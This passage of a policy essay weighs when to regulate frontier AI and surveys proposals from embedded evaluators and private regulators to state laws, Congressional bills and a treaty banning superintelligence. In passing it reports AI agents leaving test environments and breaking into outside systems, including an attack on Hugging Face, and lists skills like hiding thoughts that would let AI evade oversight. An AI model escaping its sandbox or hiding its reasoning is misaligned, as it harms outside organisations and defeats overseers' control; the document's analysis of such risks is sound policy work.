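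The method depends on a secure sandbox, and the Hugging Face attack began in a setting that OpenAI had meant to be restricted. The method also depends on honest reporting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that laboratories are well placed to learn about a technology's harms but have little incentive to report what they believe if the regulator might then stop them. This weakens the case for waiting if the evidence has to come from the companies, since legislators may first need to pass a law to make sure they get it.

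### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society can switch it off at any time, after which incomes stop growing and the risk ends. The best moment to stop is when

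value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10

Jones starts from a ratio of about six in the United States. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on a number γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones's formula gives:

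| γ | Years before stopping | Income multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI, yet one might accept a 33% risk of extinction and the other only 2%, because they value wealth differently. Bostrom notes that the society in Jones's model also accepts far more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. But Jones assumes that society can stop whenever it chooses. People who warn that time to act is running out doubt this, and if they might be right, society should be more reluctant to start.

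### Bostrom's case for speed and a late pause

In 2014 Bostrom warned that humanity would have only one chance to get superintelligence right. In a 2026 paper, he considers when people alive today should want it. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

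(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should launch at once, because safety research can reduce the risk while they wait. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people value every year of life equally:

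| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The case for waiting depends heavily on learning something useful. If safety research achieves nothing, as in the first row, people in this model should accept even an 80% risk immediately.

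Bostrom then allows the rate of safety progress to vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system capable of AGI, so he favours reaching that point quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also adds repeated safety tests, which the system can pass or fail. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The tests help only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

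The delays are short partly because Bostrom's formula simplifies the death rate. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, about 200 million, whereas the real rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Fewer people would die during a delay than the formula assumes, so the best delays are probably longer. With the real death rate, the 8-month delay in the table would become several years.

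In the paper, Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best for those generations if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". That reading is fair to Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI, but not to the pause he wants afterwards. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

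Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong is useful to both sides. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. Bostrom prefers that the leading company pause by itself and use up its lead, but he estimates that lead at only a few months, much less than the delays he often recommends. A longer pause would need either an agreement or a government with the power to impose one, and somebody would have to create that power before the critical moment.

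### Geoffrey Irving and disputes that may outlast the chance to act

All of these models assume that useful evidence arrives in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, doubts this. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure to express how many basic questions remain open, not as a precise estimate, and expects those questions to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

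If Irving is right, waiting has almost no option value. People would give up time without learning whether AI was dangerous, so q is 1 in the simple calculation. With p at 10%, the threshold falls from 31 to 10, and with p at 50% it is 2.

The disputes will probably last. *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute, who argues that the evidence can't settle most debates about AI because they concern futures nobody has seen, so people turn to philosophy or politics instead. Even when evidence exists, scientists accept it slowly. An essay from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, attributes this to their conservative rules about what counts as evidence, which can make a field much slower to reach the truth than some individuals in it. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide warms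 the planet, but governments didn't adopt their first climate treaty until 1992.

Tests on today's models also can't fully show whether companies' alignment plans would still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman, which is the question Irving cares about most. According to a summary of his interview in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he thinks the plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence they would survive that change.

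His claim is too strong if it means that evidence changes nobody's mind. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will remain much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement, and researchers are already measuring this. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he also lists four skills that an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Researchers can test for all four, although a system's ability to hide its thoughts makes the tests harder to trust. So legislators can expect to learn a good deal about AI's abilities, but much less about what a superintelligence would try to do.

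Irving's argument also creates a problem for his own remedy. If experts can't settle their disputes in time, a pause that lasts until they agree might never end. People who want a pause therefore need another condition for ending it, such as a time limit or a set of tests.

### Adam Thierer and permissionless innovation

Thierer draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and society should deal with problems as they appear. If governments base policy on hypothetical worst cases, he writes, the best cases will never happen. He expects people to adapt with help from education, the courts and existing law. He points to the internet, which grew quickly in the United States under light regulation.

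Thierer's view has considerable historical support. People have repeatedly predicted disaster from new technologies. GZERO Media's column cites early alarm about the printing press and radio, but society adapted to both. In terms of the simple calculation, he thinks p is usually small, q is close to zero, and C is larger than it looks because nobody sees the inventions a rule prevented.

That record is weaker evidence about q than about p. It shows that people often exaggerate the dangers of new technology, but it couldn't include a disaster that ended civilisation, since nobody would be here to record it. AI might also copy itself and resist being switched off, which printing presses couldn't do.

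Thierer accepts precautionary rules when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A permanent loss of control would clearly be irreversible and catastrophic, so he and Irving disagree mainly about whether it is probable and immediate enough. They also disagree about the burden of proof, which Thierer puts on people who want to restrict a technology and a pause like Irving's puts on the companies that want to build it. If the evidence won't arrive in time, whoever has to supply it will lose the argument. Putting that burden on regulators is reasonable for a homework chatbot, whose mistakes are easy to correct, but much less reasonable for a system that could make correction impossible.

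### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

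This reasoning is sensible at 0.1%, but critics object that it sets no lower limit on the probabilities worth acting on. Someone who counts ten quadrillion possible future people could claim that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves ten million lives, and nobody could check the estimate. Philosophers call a similar puzzle "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward so large that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over.

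The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. An early law might have a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a permanent world tyranny, or of preventing a cure for ageing that would have saved everyone. When both sides can cite tiny chances of vast losses, the choice between them depends on numbers that nobody can estimate.

The objection is convincing against anyone who relies only on the size of the loss. It doesn't refute Irving, Christiano or Hubinger, whose estimates range from about 10% to about 50%. Those estimates may be wrong, but they aren't tiny, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

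Capping the loss at $100 trillion is one way to check whether an argument depends on the loss being vast. With p at 10% and q at 30%, a law that costs $100 billion easily passes the test, since the loss is 1,000 times the cost and the threshold is 31. If p is only 1%, the threshold rises to 331 and the law still passes, but a law that costs $1 trillion no longer does. If p and q are each 0.1%, the threshold is almost a million, and even the cheaper law fails.

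## Ways to bring AI companies under public control

A government that decides not to wait still has to choose what to adopt. Its options range from outsiders whom a company invites in to an international ban on superintelligence:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Outsiders the company admits | Nobody, except through bad publicity | Already begun |
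| Licensed private regulators | Private bodies, within limits set by government | The same bodies | The bodies, by withdrawing approval | After a new law |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body | The body and the agency | After a new law |
| State transparency laws | The company, on topics the state chooses | State officials and the public | State attorneys general | In force in California |
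| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The European Commission | The Commission | In force |
| Federal testing or licensing | Congress and the Commerce Department | Government or licensed testers | The Commerce Department | After a new law, in stages |
| Prohibition | Governments, by treaty | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Governments, with sanctions or force | After a treaty |

A company can escape the stricter arrangements less easily, but most of them take longer to start.

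### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would give a team of outsiders lasting access to an AI company. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models during training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Protecting those secrets is understandable, but it lets each company decide what evaluators may see.

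Bank regulators have used a similar method for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. Unlike outsiders invited in by an AI company, these examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business.

Even so, examiners can miss a great deal. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion, although the agency had dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the agency had not followed up on reports that the traders were breaking their risk limits. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Evaluators at AI companies could become deferential too, so they would need to rotate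 regularly and report to a superior outside the company who has to respond.

Embedded evaluators suit the argument for self-regulation because they leave technical decisions to the company and need no law. But they do little to answer the argument against delay while the company can dismiss the evaluators. A voluntary scheme may also make a law seem less urgent, as it did in earlier experiments with environmental programmes. Amodei seems to accept this, since thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Senator Adam Schiff of California wants Congress to require independent monitors at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

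### Private regulators that companies choose

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wants private bodies to do most of the regulating. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several such bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer could choose one, submit to its checks and in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

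Ball would have these bodies regulate the whole company rather than individual models. He points out that companies update their models almost every week, and a threshold written for one kind of model can miss the next. His approach avoids much of the trouble with compute thresholds and also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it expects lawsuits to cost. If membership costs $100 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $500 million a year for customers' misuse would join, while one that expects to pay $50 million would not. A small developer with few customers and little money to lose might stay out even if its model was just as dangerous. Protecting members from liability would also weaken their incentive to take care. Amodei rejects this kind of exchange, and writes that complying with AI regulation should not protect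 a company that fails to take reasonable care.

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system they called regulatory markets. Government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete, so they would have reason to find cheaper and better ways to check compliance. In June 2026, Amodei named regulatory markets as one way to organise the testing of frontier models.

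Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator. Government would have to catch lenient regulators and revoke their licences, which is easier when it can count failures. It could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by accidents per million miles, but it can't wait for superintelligences to escape before judging a regulator of AI. Thomas argues that officials would therefore have to run their own tests to check the private regulators' results, duplicating the regulators' work. In Ball's system, all of a regulator's members could lose their legal protection because of one member's lapse, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Thomas doubts this would work for a regulator with only a few members.

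### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has reason to go easy on it. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For a random group of factories, the economists and the state regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

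Few AI proposals go that far. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn would let companies pay their auditors directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would stop a company from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but not from replacing a strict auditor.

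Gujarat's solution is harder to apply to AI because it requires a supply of qualified auditors to assign. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. If only three firms can do the work, a regulator can rotate them but can't easily dismiss one. The regulator may have to train or hire more evaluators before independent auditing can achieve much.

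### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

Thomas's plan, published by Lawfare in April 2026, would turn the Frontier Model Forum into something like FINRA. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members' fees would pay for the staff, so the Forum could offer market salaries.

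Suppose a model scores above the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The developer would have to run further tests and give the results to the Forum before release. If it released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

This plan comes closest to satisfying both arguments. Company experts would help write the rules and could update them quickly, and a careless company could not leave. Compulsory membership matters because xAI did not belong to the Forum when Thomas wrote. A statute could also remove the antitrust obstacle to safety agreements between competitors.

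FINRA's history also includes serious failures by self-regulators. In 1994 two finance professors found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the board of the dealers' own organisation, which was supposed to police them. Thomas expects closer scrutiny of AI companies because there are so few of them, but a small group can also agree on lenient rules more easily. If 12 companies each had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to give outsiders a majority.

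Thomas is less worried that large companies would use the rules to keep out newcomers, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train. That is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it doesn't address rules that require a method only the leading companies have. The agency would need to notice and reject such rules.

The Forum already exists, so it could draft rules while Congress debated the law. But the rules would not be binding until Congress acted, and Congress might use the voluntary draft as an excuse not to act.

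### State laws and attempts to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Each company mostly decides what its framework contains. But the law gives some force to promises that used to be voluntary, because the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own rules.

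SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real". Officials could prevent this only if they had the power to reject an inadequate framework.

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version before signing it in December 2025. The signed law requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The highest penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect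 in January 2027.

California also adopted a weaker form of Ball's plan. SB 813 began as a proposal to license independent organisations that could give the AI companies they verified some protection from lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more modest version on September 9, 2026. A court may treat an audit under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Audits are voluntary. The weaker legal protection makes it harder for a careless company to use an audit to avoid liability, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for one.

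A companion law, AB 1405, will bar auditors from checking their own earlier work, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may perform the audits it covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Newsom has since ordered officials to start much of the system in 2027 and to study stricter measures, including evaluators inside the companies and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

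Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft bill published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Business software groups supported the draft, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the override, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

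A single national rule would spare companies from following up to 50 different ones. This is a good argument for replacing state laws with a federal law of equal strength, but a weak one for removing them before one exists. Even a three-year override of state laws is long for AI. At their present pace, METR's time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold.

### What the European Union can already do

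The EU has the strongest AI law in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order developers to reduce risks. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

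The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that found only narrow exceptions for AI that companies use internally, but adds that nobody has worked out in much detail how the duties apply to such AI. This matters because a model could escape control before its developer sells it. If the exemption covers internal tests, the Commission can act only after the most dangerous stage may have passed.

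The Commission also can't stop an American company from training a model in the United States. It can make the company choose between giving up a dangerous practice and losing its European customers. Losing those sales is a strong threat to most businesses, but a weaker one to a company that thinks it is about to build superintelligence.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broad laws on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan now sponsors a revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft.

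| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates companies | Licensed private organisations | Licensed private organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by government |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Government may set them |

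FRONTIER leaves companies the most discretion. As introduced in July, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed organisation. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

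The high thresholds protect small companies from the costs. But amuseonx warns that if very few organisations had licences to assess AI companies, a newcomer that grew past the thresholds could run out of money while it waited for an appointment. The bill partly accounts for this risk by requiring Congress's auditor to study the supply of assessors every year. The thresholds would also exempt a well-funded company from continuous assessment if it trained a dangerous model but sold nothing, because it would have no revenue.

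MONITOR would give officials a clearer chance to stop a model, because developers would need their approval before releasing one. SAFE would go further by letting evaluators test models before a company used them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The government could limit how fast capabilities grew and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

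SAFE therefore addresses the danger of losing control better than the other two, but much of it would take effect late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, six months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. Legislators could shorten the wait by requiring incident reports and access for evaluators immediately and setting detailed standards later.

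From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. So far, SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other bills have none.

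#### Narrower bills

Some members want to pass a smaller bill first. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with rules due 90 days after the bill became law. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests. Legislators introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it apparently would not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

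The American AI Security Act would make companies give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model. That protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few experts would approve models by default. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but the bill would need to add loss of control to address the whole danger.

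Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a stricter system, similar to the licensing of national banks. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would give them a personal reason to be careful, which a fine on the company does not. But letting Congress vote on whether each company may exist would invite political favours and revenge, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

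#### What a penalty is worth

Many of the penalties are small for the companies they are supposed to deter. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could earn the money for each penalty in the time shown:

| Law or bill | Highest penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
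| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 3.5 hours for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |

If a company expects to gain $1 billion by releasing a model early, a $1 million fine won't stop it, even if punishment is certain. Fines can still matter because they come with investigations and bad publicity, but the power to block a model is a much stronger threat, since it takes away the gain.

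### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed both a weak law and a fairly strong one within two months. Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government stop a model only if the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt at least 51 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

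Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and could prevent a stronger law later. The requirement for a judge has some merit, because it would protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it for its opinions. But a swarm of AI agents can spread through computer networks in hours. A better rule would let the department stop a model immediately and require a judge to review the order within days. FRONTIER takes roughly this approach to emergencies.

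On November 30, Amodei asked for considerably more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before they begin to train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies. Authorities could stop training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
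3. Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and authorities could block a model whose developer did not meet them.

Federal law would set a minimum in most areas, and states could go further.

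The waiting period is the most original part. If each new model had to wait 60 days before it could help build its successor, a company could complete at most about six rounds of self-improvement a year, or about four with a 90-day wait, even if training took no time. The wait would give people time to study each model, but it wouldn't limit how much each round improved the next model. The rule would also need a clear test of what counts as "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

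Anthropic is trying a self-imposed 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January. Both are real sacrifices, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference suggests that a company may be willing to accept a much longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

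Thezvi supports most of the principles but worries that the reports and audits would not affect a company that wanted to evade them. A careless company could produce a long risk report that met every formal requirement. Authorities would need to reject bad reports and block models often enough that companies expected it.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, thinks that slower development would only postpone the danger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published by TIME in September 2026, he urged governments not to wait for another warning. He explained his proposal more fully that month in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, for the British broadcaster LBC. Countries would ban superintelligence at home, continue to develop other AI and work together to stop anyone else from building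 superintelligence. He wants a coalition of strong countries, backed by "credible deterrence", rather than a global regulator.

Miotti urges governments to act quickly, partly because superintelligence might arrive soon and partly because a ban could become harder to enforce. Today, training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which inspectors can find. In Persuasion, he warned that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make such projects too small to detect within a few years. A government that waited for proof of danger might then be unable to enforce a ban even if its citizens wanted one.

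Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill on September 8 that would ban superintelligence and require Britain to seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban. According to WLRN, their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". This would ban AI that only equals people, and judges would have to decide how many tasks it must match them on. The definition also depends on what a system can do after training, when a ban might come too late.

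#### The draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid that problem by limiting the computing used in training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

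| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times the limit, so nobody could train a model like it again, though people could keep using existing models. The ban could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

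To enforce it, governments would locate AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence. Anyone keeping together more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would take about two years to reach the upper limit. A small hidden group of chips would therefore pose little danger at first.

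But better algorithms would soon weaken that protection. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability by three quarters each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about six weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a few researchers are working on. To enforce the ban, a government would have to watch scientists closely, which gives some support to Bostrom's fear that a long pause could lead to oppressive surveillance.

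Inspectors would also have to check what the permitted chips were doing, because a model can gain abilities from extra computing after training. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI at that stage. Most already have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state determined to cheat, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to the chips until better technology is ready.

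#### States that refuse to join

A ban in one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect that if the two countries agree to a ban, most others will follow, persuaded by security guarantees, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions.

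The two powers are far from agreement, and neither welcomed even the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, as Alberto recounts. The history of nuclear weapons is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine, but North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world could live with one more nuclear state, but an AI agreement would have to succeed every time if a single secret project could create a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

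A treaty that some states might eventually break could still be worth having, because it would give researchers more time. Sanctions would slow a country that depended on imported chips. Threats of force are more dangerous, since the target might have nuclear weapons or misread an inspection as preparation for an attack.

A ban also has drawbacks, even if everyone obeys it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that more advanced AI might help people develop vaccines or prevent other disasters, and calls such bans "unrealistic and ineffectual". Existing models could still do some of that work under the draft agreement, but people would give up whatever better models might have achieved.

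Ball asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without building it first. He expects a ban would lead governments to create an official project to build it, which would put the technology under the control of institutions that already have armies and police. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to Marketing AI Institute. Researchers could learn something from weaker systems, so the objection doesn't rule out a long ban, but it does mean a treaty should specify who may end the ban, on what evidence, and who would control the first system built afterwards.

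Governments that aren't ready to sign an agreement could still prepare for one by tracking chips and testing inspection methods. The White House has taken a much smaller step, an AI incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in November. The hotline lets each government warn the other after an incident, but neither has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
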